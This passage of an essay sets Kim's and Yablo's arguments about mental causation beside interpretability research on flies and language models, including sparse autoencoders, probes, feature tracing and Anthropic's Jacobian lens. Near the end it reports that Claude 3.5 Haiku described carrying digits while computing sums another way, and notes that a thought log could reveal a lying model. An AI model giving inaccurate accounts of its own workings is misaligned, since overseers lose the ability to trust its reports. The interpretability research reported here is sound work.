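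Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, ran further tests on the same 50 models. When real flies see a stationary pattern of repeated dark-to-light gradients, they turn as if it were moving, and they turn much less when experimenters silence T4 and T5. Dhawan predicted that at least 35 of the models would signal motion in the direction flies turn. Only three did for each of two mirror-image versions of the pattern, and none did for both. So a model can be right about what many cells prefer and still fail to reproduce something the whole circuit does.

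Dhawan also silenced T4 and T5 in the models. In 40 of them, this abolished the measured response to motion in at least six of eight film clips. The other ten kept more of the response, so they must have relied partly on other cells. An explanation of how the fly detects motion may therefore be true of one model but false of another with identical wiring and training. Lappalainen's team had found that models with fewer errors tended to have more realistic cells (a correlation of 0.60). But Dhawan cites a 2026 study in which Karaneen and colleagues retrained such models and found that similar success at the task does not reliably identify the ones whose cells match experiments.

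*Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) describes a model based on the connectome of an adult fly's brain. The researchers trained it to recognise colours and shapes and to compare numbers of things. They report that it did as well as or better than networks with the same numbers of neurons and synapses but partly random connections. This is evidence that the fly's wiring is good for seeing, but weaker evidence of what any particular circuit is for, because wiring that can learn to tell apart colours, shapes and numbers is compatible with several functions.

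Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, predicted from the connections alone that six types of cell in the fly respond to the orientation of edges and belong to a circuit for seeing form. He already had an idea of what such a circuit might do, because physiologists had known since the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel around 1960 that cells in a cat's brain respond to edges at particular orientations. An engineer who has heard of adders can look for them on a chip in much the same way. Seung presents his conclusions as predictions for others to test by recording from the cells.

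## Whether a concept causes anything beyond what its parts cause

A biologist needs general ideas such as *edge* and *upward motion* to explain how a fly sees. But the fly turns because particular cells excite or inhibit others at particular moments. Several philosophers have resisted the conclusion that general concepts only help people to understand a brain, while the cells cause everything it does. One of their best-known examples is a peg that won't go through a hole.

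### Putnam's peg

A board has a round hole 1 inch across and a square hole with 1-inch sides. A cubical peg with 15/16-inch edges passes through the square hole but not the round one. Geometry explains this, since opposite corners of the peg's face are about 1.33 inches apart (15/16 × √2), which is wider than the round hole. As long as the peg and the board are rigid, it doesn't matter whether they are wood or steel. Hilary Putnam used this example in the 1970s, including in *Philosophy and our mental life* (1975), to defend what he called the "autonomy of our mental life".

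Someone could instead list the position of every particle in the peg and the board, and calculate from the laws of physics that the peg will get stuck. Putnam thought that this calculation, even if possible, would bury the relevant facts in irrelevant ones. So one might deduce what a system does from a description of its particles without explaining it. Lugg replied in *Putnam on reductionism* that reducing one science to another requires only a deduction, however unrevealing.

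Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, thinks that describing the particles does explain why the peg gets stuck, only in more detail than Putnam wanted. He contrasts this with saying that the peg gets stuck because it is green, since the colour, unlike the particles, plays no part in the result. He regards the choice between a short general explanation and a long detailed one as a matter of taste.

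That seems too dismissive of geometry, which shows at once that a steel peg of the same size would also get stuck. A calculation about one wooden peg doesn't show this, although repeating the calculation for steel would. The particle story therefore omits an explanation but no facts. The example gives a good reason to mention shapes, but no reason to think that squareness pushes against the rim in addition to the particles. As Sober points out, we can't test the shape separately, because nobody can change the peg's shape while leaving all its particles as they are.

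### One kind, many materials

In *Special Sciences* (1974), Fodor opposed the view that every true theory in sciences such as psychology and economics should eventually reduce to physics. One of his examples was Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good, which applies whether people pay in shell beads, banknotes or signed cheques. These payments have nothing interesting in common physically, so no single physical kind matches *payment*. Philosophers call this *multiple realisation*. If cogs, transistors and nerve cells could all carry the concept *triangle*, no single physical kind would match that concept either.

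A reductionist can still derive a general law case by case. If every triangle detector is made of cogs, transistors or nerve cells, and physics shows that each of these three types responds to a triangle, then every triangle detector responds to a triangle. Fodor objected that "cogs or transistors or nerve cells" is a list and not a genuine kind, so a statement about it can't be a law. Sober answers with the law that water at a certain pressure boils above 100°C, which also covers a list of cases, such as 101°C and 102°C. He thinks the derivation makes the general law less mysterious, whether or not it contains the word "or".

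The derivation shows that the law holds, but not why three such different devices behave alike. This might be because all three average over the same transformations, as in Pitts and McCulloch's design. That explanation depends on how the devices are organised, not on what they are made of. So Fodor's argument counts against identifying a concept with one type of cell or substance, but it leaves open whether a concept is a form of organisation.

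Povich and Craver's *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence* describes another reply, from William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale. They suggest that multiple realisation may seem common only because we describe what things do loosely and what they are made of precisely. If we recorded how fast each triangle detector works and which badly drawn figures it misses, the detector made of cogs and the one made of nerve cells might turn out to do different things.

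### Dennett's real patterns

In "True Believers" (1981), Daniel Dennett asked what a Martian who could predict everything from physics would miss. The Martian hears a woman on the telephone with her husband, who is coming home within the hour with his boss. She asks him to buy wine on the way. A human listener predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by calculating the paths of countless particles, and can't see how the human did it so easily. It has missed a pattern, namely that the husband would still have brought the wine if he had taken another road or she had used other words.

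Dennett developed the idea in "Real Patterns" (1991), using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. One arrangement of five cells, called a *glider*, reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. If nothing is in its way, it will be 100 cells further along after 400 steps. Working this out by updating every cell of a 200-by-200 grid would take 16 million updates. Dennett held that a pattern is real if some description of it is shorter than a list of every element, even if the description is only roughly accurate.

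This is a reasonable test of whether a pattern is there for anyone to find, but a pattern can pass it without causing anything. A cyclist's shadow moves along a wall in a way that is easy to describe and predict. Yet the shadow's position now doesn't cause its position a second later, because the cyclist and the sun cause both. A critic of Dennett could say concepts are like the shadow.

### Kim's exclusion argument

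Jaegwon Kim turned this suspicion into an argument, which he set out most fully in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998). Suppose a driver takes a traffic light to be red and moves a foot to the brake. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Any physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. The foot's movement is a physical event, and its sufficient physical cause is the state of the driver's brain just before, together with the driver's nerves and muscles.
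3. An event can't have two distinct sufficient causes at the same time, unless it is a case of overdetermination, as when two bullets reach someone's heart together and either would have killed.
4. The foot's movement is not a case of overdetermination.
5. The driver's use of the concept *red* is distinct from the physical state.
6. So the driver's use of the concept does not cause the foot to move.

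Anyone who thinks the concept causes the movement must reject one of the first five statements. For beliefs and similar states, Kim rejected statement 5. If using the concept just is being in that physical state, then using it causes whatever the state causes.

Fodor's argument from multiple realisation supports statement 5. This is awkward for Fodor and Putnam, because the more firmly they separate concepts from physical states, the less concepts seem to cause.

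The argument is compatible with Kim's view that wholes can do things their parts can't. In Povich and Craver's example, two stacked toothpicks can catapult a raisin, although neither could alone. Statement 2 is about the organised brain, with all its connections, and Kim asks whether a concept does anything that the organised brain doesn't already do.

Statement 3 is the most debatable. *The Metaphysics of Emergence* has a weaker version, which allows at most one "complete and wholly independent explanation" of an event. If a concept depends on the driver's brain, the two explanations are not wholly independent, so the weaker version allows both. Kim needs the stronger principle in statement 3, and a trained pigeon may be a counterexample to it.

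### Yablo's pigeon

In an example Stephen Yablo introduced in 1992, a pigeon named Sophie has been trained to peck at red things and nothing else. She sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) contrasts the claim that the triangle's red colour made her peck with the claim that its scarlet colour did. The table shows what she would do when shown each of six cards.

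| Card | Red? | Scarlet? | Does Sophie peck? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet triangle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Crimson triangle | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maroon triangle | Yes | No | Yes |
| Scarlet square | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Orange triangle | No | No | No |
| Blue triangle | No | No | No |

Changing the triangle from scarlet to crimson or maroon makes no difference to the pecking, but changing it to orange or blue stops it. The "Red?" column matches the pecking for every card, while the "Scarlet?" column does not for crimson and maroon, so "scarlet" is too specific a description of the cause. "Coloured" would be too general, since the orange and blue cards are also coloured.

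Yablo calls a cause that fits its effect in this way *proportional*, and *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* makes this precise using *screening off*. One candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have happened had the first occurred without the second. Sophie would still have pecked if the card had been red but not scarlet, so red screens off scarlet. She would not have pecked if it had been coloured but not red, so "coloured" does not screen off red. Yablo treats red as a part of scarlet, since being scarlet is being red and something more. A proportional cause must screen off everything more specific that includes it, and none of its more general parts may screen it off.

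The example bears on Kim's statement 3. The card's scarlet colour was enough to make Sophie peck, and scarlet is not the same property as red. If a sufficient cause prevented any other property from being causally relevant, the card's redness would have been irrelevant to Sophie's pecking. Hardly anyone would accept that, because her trainer had taught her to peck at red.

### Repainting the card

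According to the philosopher of science James Woodward, one variable causes another, roughly, if intervening on the first, while leaving other influences alone, would change the second. For Sophie, the intervention is to repaint the card without changing its shape, the lighting or how hungry she is. Let R be 1 if the card is red and 0 if it isn't, and let P be 1 if she pecks and 0 if she doesn't. Then P = R, and changing R always changes P.

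Suppose we use a variable that is 1 for scarlet and 0 for every other colour. Changing it from 1 to 0 has no definite result, because the new colour could be crimson, which she pecks at, or blue, which she doesn't. A variable with a separate value for every shade avoids this problem. We could then predict her behaviour perfectly from a list of the shades she pecks at and the shades she doesn't. The list would leave out no fact about her pecking, but it would give the same result for scarlet, crimson and maroon without showing what they share.

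Woodward's earlier work treated this repetition as a flaw in the list. According to *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a survey of the debate, he later dropped the requirement to avoid such repetition and held only that proportionality permits us to use a general variable such as R. The later view seems easier to defend, because the list of shades is accurate and may be useful to someone.

Scientific American's *Experiments in Discrimination* reports that a pigeon trained to peck at light of one wavelength also pecks at others, but less often as the difference grows. For such a bird, a change from scarlet to crimson could alter how often it pecks. "Red" might be proportional to whether it pecks at all, while the exact wavelength is proportional to the rate.

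Sober makes a similar point about smoking. In his example, each cigarette contains one of two harmful ingredients. One gives cancer to 30 per cent of the people who smoke it, and the other to 10 per cent. If equal numbers smoke each kind, smoking gives cancer to 20 per cent overall. That figure is true, but it leaves out a difference that matters to smokers and their doctors. So the general cause is not always the better one to cite, and which cause is proportional depends on the effect.

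A cause can also be described too generally. Sophie might peck if someone gave her food, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated part of her brain. "Red card or food or tickling or stimulation" would then fit her pecking better than "red card" does, but it looks like a list of causes rather than a single cause. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* describes several ways to exclude such lists. Yablo suggests weighing proportionality against how natural a property is. Woodward would use separate variables for the card and the tickle, because an experimenter can tickle Sophie without showing her a card, and the two act through different pathways. Woodward's answer depends on facts about Sophie's nerves, so a mechanistic description helps show which general causes are genuine.

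### Replies open to Kim

Kim could say that proportionality determines which cause to cite in an explanation, not which cause produced the effect. On this view, light from a scarlet card struck Sophie's eye, and calling the card "red" only tells a listener that other shades of red would also have made her peck. This is a good objection to Yablo's stronger claim, which The Brains Blog also reports, that the scarlet colour did not cause the pecking. Similarly, hemlock killed Socrates even though other poisons would also have killed him.

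But the defender of concepts needs only the weaker claim that red and scarlet can both be relevant. *Determining the mental to physical relationship* allows this when it says that, in a sense, Sophie pecks because the patch is red *and* because it is scarlet. On Woodward's account, causal claims are about what would happen under interventions, and whether Sophie would peck at a repainted card doesn't depend on what anyone wants explained. If Kim replies that real causation is a push or a transfer of energy, and not a pattern in what would happen, the dispute is about what "cause" means.

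Kim could also point out that every case of red is some particular shade. The card's being red on this occasion just *is* its being scarlet, so there is only one cause. By the same reasoning, the driver's use of the concept on this occasion just is a particular state of the brain.

If that reply is right, the concept has effects, since it causes everything the brain state causes. But the reply doesn't explain how something mental could cause what it does "*qua* mental", or because it is mental, which is the problem the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* raises. If someone throws a heavy red brick through a window, the red thing and the heavy thing are the same brick, but the window breaks because the brick is heavy. To find out whether the colour or the weight mattered, we have to consider other bricks. Similarly, only the other cards show that redness mattered to Sophie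 and triangularity did not.

Replacement poses a further difficulty for identity. Povich and Craver borrow an example in which chess players lose a plastic rook during a game and replace it with a biscuit. The players still have the same rook, so the rook can't simply be the piece of plastic. Povich and Craver prefer to say that a mechanism *constitutes* what it does at a given time. Kim would ask whether the rook can do anything that the biscuit, given its place on the board and in the players' game, can't, and it is hard to think of anything.

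So a proportional cause need not supply any force that its more specific form lacks. Anyone with a complete mechanistic description of Sophie could work out that she would also have pecked at crimson, because that is a fact about what her eyes and brain would do. If concepts cause things the way the card's redness does, the idealist gains no cause outside the mechanism, though the reductionist has a reason to keep talking about concepts when describing causes.

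### Red on the card and red in the pigeon

The colour in the pigeon example belongs to a card outside the pigeon. A light sensor behind a red filter could produce a similar table, and nobody would say that it had a concept of red. Menzies, in *Mental Causation and the Determination Relation*, accordingly divides Yablo's argument into two steps. The first is that a specific property such as scarlet doesn't stop a general one such as red from being a cause. The second is that a mental state stands to its underlying brain state roughly as red stands to scarlet.

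For the second step, imagine that Sophie pecks whenever at least six of ten cells in her brain are firing. Of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns, 386 have at least six cells firing. A scarlet card might activate cells 1 to 6 and a crimson card cells 2 to 7. Swapping one pattern for the other doesn't affect the pecking, but silencing any of the six firing cells in either pattern stops it. The proportional cause is that at least six cells are firing, whichever they are. Povich and Craver argue similarly that the electrical impulse matters when a nerve cell releases its chemical messenger, and that the exact arrangement of ions matters only so far as it affects the voltage.

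Critics say that minds and brains don't fit the model of colours and shades. *Determination and mental causation* (1997) argues this for two common theories of what mental states are, and *Crimson brain, red mind* adds that nothing can be a specific form of two unrelated general properties. But one state of Sophie's brain might make it true both that she sees red and that she is hungry. Yablo can avoid this objection because his idea of a part also covers combinations. Redness is a part of being red and round, and a pigeon trained to peck at red, round patches pecks partly because they are red. In the same way, seeing red and being hungry could both be parts of one brain state.

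Even so, "at least six cells are firing" describes a detector. For Sophie to have a *concept* of red, the same state would also have to guide her inferences, such as whether a berry is ripe. If changing that state changed all those inferences together, we would have much better evidence that she had the concept. Researchers can try such interventions far more easily on trained networks than on pigeons.

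A further question is whether the state's standing for *red* makes a difference to the pecking. The duplicate devices built to find triangles and arrowheads print the same word, so if their states have different contents, the difference seems to have no effect on the printing. Critics can say, in Yablo's own terms, that the inner state screens off the content.

Yablo replies that his principle forbids only a cause's own parts from screening it off. So many different inner states can realize the belief that one is in Paris that none of them is part of the belief. A stricter principle would require that no rival screen off a genuine cause and that a genuine cause screen off every rival. This would eliminate almost every candidate. He supposes that each of these conditions has an even chance of holding for any pair of rivals. A candidate then survives each rival with probability 1/4, and the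 chance that all n candidates fail is (1 − (1/4)ⁿ⁻¹)ⁿ, which is 56 per cent for two candidates and 98 per cent for five.

This answers the objection, but it doesn't show that content causes anything. A dropped coin would usually make a different sound if it had a different value, because coins of different values differ in size and shape, but the value does nothing to produce the sound. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* uses this example against accounts of causation that rely only on what would have happened otherwise. Content might depend on the inner state in the same way that the coin's value depends on its size and shape.

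Content has a better claim to be a cause when the effect involves the surroundings. In one of Yablo's examples, someone who sees a ball and catches it has an accurate, continually updated representation of where it is. Had the ball flown a little to the left, they would still have caught it, although their inner state and arm movement would both have been different. Likewise, the state of Sophie's nerves is enough to explain why her neck muscles contracted. But to explain why her beak hit a red card, and would still have hit it had the card been a few inches further along, we also have to mention that her inner state matched the card's position and colour.

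Dretske's later theory gives content a role in the past as well. The trainer rewarded Sophie for pecking when a red card was present, so the inner state came to control her pecking because it indicated red. The resulting wiring now moves her beak whether or not the next card is red.

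## Finding the concepts that trained networks use

Researchers can record everything in a *language model*, a network trained to predict the next piece of a text. They can also replace its state for one input with its state for another and see whether its output changes. Nobody can do this with a pigeon's brain, replacing its state for a red card with its state for a blue one to see whether the bird still pecks. In Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model by today's standards, each *token* (a word or part of a word) has a list of 4,096 activations after each of 32 layers. A paragraph of 100 tokens therefore produces about 13 million numbers, none of them labeled "triangle" or "Texas", for example.

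The search for such labels is a large part of *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how trained networks work inside. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare a network's features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could find them. Unlike those physicists, people who study networks already have all the measurements, but they don't know how to group them.

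### Choosing the parts

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers in the mid-2010s inspected units one at a time and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. But many units respond to several unrelated things, so assigning one meaning to each unit would be wrong for most networks.

One explanation is that a network needs to represent more features than it has units, so it represents each feature by a *direction*, a fixed pattern across many units. Suppose a layer has only two units, whose activations can be negative, and must represent three features. It could use the patterns A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. A later unit can measure a feature by using that feature's two numbers as its weights and replacing a negative total with zero. If only A is present, the result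 is 1 for A and 0 for B and C. If A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the results for A and B are 0.5 instead of 1. Three features can therefore share two units, with errors only when more than one is present.

Researchers call this arrangement *superposition*. It suits text, because most features are absent from most sentences. A layer with thousands of units has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than units. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, quote a mistaken estimate that 100 dimensions can easily hold 100,000 directions at 88 to 92 degrees to one another. With that many directions in 100 dimensions, at least one pair must be 5.7 degrees or more away from a right angle.

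To find the directions, researchers often train a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a small extra network that copies a layer's activations by way of a much larger set of units, most of which have to stay at zero. If x is the list of activations and x̂ the copy, then

a = max(0, Wx + b), x̂ = Da + c, loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + … + aₙ).

The first part of the loss is the squared error of the copy. The second part grows with the total activation of the autoencoder's units, so training favours copies that use few units, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Each column of D is a direction in the original layer and a proposed feature.

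The penalty can produce features that the network doesn't use. Suppose a network has four activations, for red, blue, square and triangle, and handles colour and shape separately. A red square gives (1, 0, 1, 0). An autoencoder with one unit each for red, blue, square and triangle copies this perfectly with two units at 1, for a loss of 2λ. A second autoencoder instead has one unit each for red squares, red triangles, blue squares and blue triangles. Engineers usually fix the length of each unit's direction at 1, so the direction for red squares is (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0). One unit at 1.41 then copies the red square perfectly, for a loss of only 1.41λ. Training would therefore favour the second autoencoder, which has no unit for red or for square.

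Another common design has no penalty and keeps only the k largest activations. With k = 1, only the second autoencoder can copy a red square. With k = 2, both can, and the loss favours neither.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained a second autoencoder on the directions that a first one had found. Many of the directions that a large autoencoder lists as simple turned out to be combinations of simpler ones. A unit for Einstein, for example, broke down into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The researchers also moved units from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and found that the smaller one had missed some information altogether.

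The features an autoencoder finds also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data but different random starting weights. Each had about 131,000 units, and only 30 per cent of the features appeared in both. They found this dependence on starting weights in three language models, and it was stronger for autoencoders that keep only the k largest activations.

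The 30 per cent may be disproportionately important. Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, cites research by Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues in which the features that reappear are mostly a small set that matter to what the model does. Shani would rather build concepts into models than look for them afterwards. But a model with a built-in unit for "red" could identify colours in some other way, so researchers would still have to check what it uses.

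Williams and colleagues conclude that a network has no single correct division into parts, and that the best one depends on what a researcher wants to explain or control. Some divisions are still better than others, whereas Hegel thought that all divisions of a mere aggregate would be equally good. In the example with coloured shapes, a researcher could change "red" to "blue" in the activations and see whether this affects later layers in the same way for squares and triangles. If it does, the network uses colour as a separate part, and the unit for red squares is a product of the loss.

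### Naming the parts

Researchers usually name an autoencoder's unit by reading the texts that activate it most, or by using another language model to generate a label from them. As with the Halle Berry neuron, the label may be wrong, because those texts may have several things in common, any of which could activate the unit.

Beckmann and Queloz describe how researchers at Anthropic tested the label "Golden Gate Bridge" in 2024 for a unit in an autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet. The unit responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, but only weakly to other bridges and famous landmarks. When the researchers raised the unit's activation, the model began to bring up the bridge in answer to unrelated questions. For example, it named the bridge when asked about the most fattening food at McDonald's. This shows that the direction corresponding to the unit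 can affect what the model writes. It is weaker evidence of what the direction normally does, because the researchers had raised the activation far above its usual level.

A label can be too broad, too narrow or both. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of examples and a unit as the set of inputs that activate it, so researchers can count the inputs that are in one set but not the other. In the paper's illustration, several units respond to every tiger, but one of them also responds to cars. The inputs that activate all these units at once match "tiger" more closely.

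They also prove that some concepts can't be matched this way. Suppose a network represents size as one number, 1 for small, 2 for medium and 3 for large. A single unit can pick out everything above a threshold or everything below it, so no single unit can pick out "medium". Two units can do it together, one active above 1.5 and the other below 2.5. But no set of units that must all be active can pick out "small or large" and exclude "medium", because 2 lies between 1 and 3.

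Counting can't distinguish between two labels that fit all the same examples, as "triangle" and "arrowhead" did for the duplicate devices. The researcher has to find or make pictures that only one of the labels fits.

Sometimes no label fits because people have no word for what the unit responds to. Zhang and colleagues note that Nick Cammarata has argued that units which seem to have several meanings often detect one consistent pattern. Tigers and cars might share something that English doesn't name. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people will have to invent words for such concepts. They showed how to add a new word to a language model by training only that word's starting activations. One new word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made them more varied.

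Those two words gave the model concepts that people already had. In a 2025 study of the chess program AlphaZero, Lisa Schut and colleagues instead looked for directions in its activations that corresponded to ideas missing from human games. They then gave four grandmasters positions that illustrated these ideas. Afterwards, the players chose AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions of the same kind. Four players is a very small sample, but the study shows how someone could learn and test a concept before anyone has named it.

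### Whether the network uses what people can read

A researcher who already has a concept in mind can look for it directly with a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether the concept is present. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, trained probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. To keep the probes from relying on sentence structure, they used pairs of similar sentences, such as one where Jake aims to reach a million followers and another where Sarah says her followers need to see something. In Llama 3 8B, the first step does not yet combine the words, and the probes worked on every layer after it.

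A probe might learn the concept from its training examples instead of finding it in the network. Abdelwahab and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the labels and scrambling the texts. They also shrank the probe from 4,096 adjustable numbers to fewer than 80, and its accuracy was still good. These are sensible checks that the information is in the activations, but they don't test whether the model uses it.

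Suppose the triangle device has a unit that is 1 for red cards and 0 for all others, and every connection from that unit has a weight of zero. A probe could read the card's colour perfectly, but the colour would make no difference to what the device prints. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues found a less extreme version of this in BERT, an early language model. They removed grammatical information from its activations and found that how easily a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much removing it worsened the model's predictions.

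Removing a part can mislead researchers, as with Gregory's howling radio. An interchange intervention is usually more informative because the researcher predicts a specific new answer, which general damage is unlikely to produce. But a replacement can work through a direction that the model doesn't normally use, as Sutter's team found with the spurious carry variable.

### Replacing Texas with California

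In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku produces "Austin" when completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas, or it might have only learned to associate "Dallas" and "capital" with "Austin".

The team used a relative of the sparse autoencoder that copies what the model's layers compute, not just their activations. They traced how strongly each feature contributed to later ones and grouped similar features by hand. One group responded to Texas, although the sentence doesn't mention it. "Dallas" features contributed to this group, which contributed to features that make the model output "Austin".

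To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas features in the original model with features from a similar sentence about Oakland, California. The model then answered "Sacramento". Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople". An association between "Dallas" and "Austin" alone would not explain these answers. The later steps could use the features for each of these territories in place of those for Texas, and they produced the correct capital each time.

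The researchers also found a direct connection from the Dallas features to "Austin" that contributed alongside the route through Texas, so the experiment doesn't show that the model always reaches "Austin" through Texas. For some territories, they had to make the new features unusually strong before the answer changed. The tracing method treats the model's choice of which earlier tokens to draw on as fixed, so it doesn't explain that choice. The team reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the texts they tried, so published examples such as this one are among the successes.

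### Representations that a model can put into words

A later Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), looked for these intermediate steps without training an autoencoder. It searched for directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text.

They measured how a small change in a layer's activations h changes the model's final activations, at the same token and at all later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts:

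J = the average of ∂h(final) / ∂h.

Multiplying a layer's activations by J, and then by the weights that turn final activations into words, gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The researchers call this method the *Jacobian lens*. The averaging matters because a direction might make the word "spider" more likely in one text and less likely in another. Effects of +2 and −2 would average to 0, while effects of +3 and +1 would average to 2, so the lens would associate the direction with "spider" only in the second case.

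In one test, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" had a high score in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, similar replacements produced the predicted answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

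Replacing the animal took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than replacing the number, which suggests that the model used the animal to find the number. If the direction for "ant" already contained a little of "6", the two replacements should have taken effect at the same depth.

Another experiment comes closer to testing for a concept. The researchers made the same change to the model's internal state for several questions, replacing "France" with "China", and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Being usable in many different inferences is part of what distinguishes a concept from a detector. But the replacement worked in only 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, or in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words.

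Gurnee and colleagues also tested how much of a readable representation affects the model's answer. For 90 questions, they found the model's representation of the middle step without using the lens, then split it into a part made of word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, yet replacing it changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of trials. Replacing the remainder did so in 28 per cent of trials, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers held the word part at its original value. A probe trained on the whole representation would have relied mostly on activity that has little influence on the answer.

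With the ten strongest word directions removed at every token across many layers, the model got almost none of the two-step questions right. It still judged whether a text was positive or negative, and answered multiple-choice questions, about as well as before.

The lens finds directions that make words likely, so those directions were almost certain to affect what the model reports, as the researchers acknowledge. It was less obvious in advance that the same directions would carry the middle steps of reasoning. The lens has no direction for anything that takes more than one token to name, and it can't name concepts that people have no word for. It can list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related. Some of its lists made no sense to the researchers.

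They compared their results with the theory of a *global workspace*, according to which the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once. In Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, two neuroscientists who developed the theory called the work a landmark but noted that about 25 word directions can be active at once, whereas people can usually hold three or four things in mind. Later analyses reduced the difference, since the 25 words seemed to express only about six ideas. The neuroscientists also pointed out that the model has no units dedicated to the workspace, and that the first draft had not shown that information enters the workspace all at once, as the theory requires. These objections affect the comparison with brains more than the claim that the model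 uses a state for "spider" to count legs.

Anthropic was studying its own models, whose internals outsiders can't inspect. But in the commentary, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the findings on a publicly available model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example, and concludes that the results don't show whether Claude has experiences.

### From features to concepts and beliefs

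Thirty-five years before these experiments, William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in "Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology" (1990) that networks of this general kind might have no separate beliefs. They trained a network with 16 input units, four middle units and one output unit on 16 statements. It learned to give a high output for true statements, such as "Dogs have fur", and a low one for false statements, such as "Fish have fur". They then trained a second network on the same 16 statements and one more, "Fish have eggs".

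People ordinarily think of beliefs as separate things that can have separate effects. Someone might believe that her e-mail is waiting at the office and that her assistant is there, but go there because of only one of these beliefs. Ramsey, Stich and Garon found no such separate beliefs in the networks, where every weight helped to store every statement. They also could not identify anything the two networks shared that counted as the belief that dogs have fur. They concluded that if human memory works like these networks, people don't have beliefs as ordinarily understood.

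Andy Clark and others replied that the order might lie in the patterns of activation. The example of three features in two units supports this reply, because a researcher can replace B with C and leave the rest alone even though both units help to represent B and C. The Dallas example resembles the example of the woman and her office, since the model has two routes to "Austin", one through Texas and one directly from Dallas. Researchers can measure how much the route through Texas contributed on a given occasion by suppressing the Texas features.

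It is harder to tell whether stored facts are separate from one another than whether passing states are. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues changed the weights in one layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the change carried over to differently worded questions. But other researchers later found that such edits often don't change the model's answers about what follows from the new fact. Facts in these networks seem more separable than the 1990 argument suggests, but not completely separable.

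Beckmann and Queloz think that language models have a kind of conceptual understanding. In their view, a model has this when it forms a feature that connects the many ways a thing can appear, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. They distinguish this from understanding the state of the world, which requires links between features, such as the link between "Michael Jordan" and "basketball player". They rank a third kind above both, in which a model replaces memorised cases with a general method, as the network that adds modulo 113 did.

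Their first kind requires less than Green or Sellars did, because a feature could respond to every description of a bridge and still be only a detector. The France and China experiment is better evidence of a concept than the feature's range of responses. A Sellarsian would still ask whether the model is answerable for its conclusions or only produces them.

Beckmann and Queloz also warn that models often use several mechanisms at once for one task. Lindsey's team found a clear example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model estimates the sum along one path and works out the last digit along another. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of carrying the 1. Someone who understood carrying could have given the same answer and explanation, but neither showed how the model had computed the sum.

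David Chalmers set a more demanding goal in "Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence" (2025). He proposed that researchers try to read out a system's attitudes to whole propositions, such as what it believes, what it wants and how probable it thinks something is. Ideally, they would keep a *thought log*, a running record of every such attitude that affects what the system does.

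A list of active features falls well short of this. "Dog", "man" and "bite" are active whether the dog bit the man or the man bit the dog. "Rain" may be active when a model predicts rain, when a user hopes for it, or when the model is writing a story in which it rains. Chalmers examined probes, sparse autoencoders and other methods and found that each could supply only part of a log. Keeping a log would also require a theory of what a state stands for, so the dispute over the frog's neurons would recur for every entry. Even an incomplete log would be useful, because someone who wants to know whether a model is lying needs to know what it takes to be true, not just what it represents.

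### A Spanish passage

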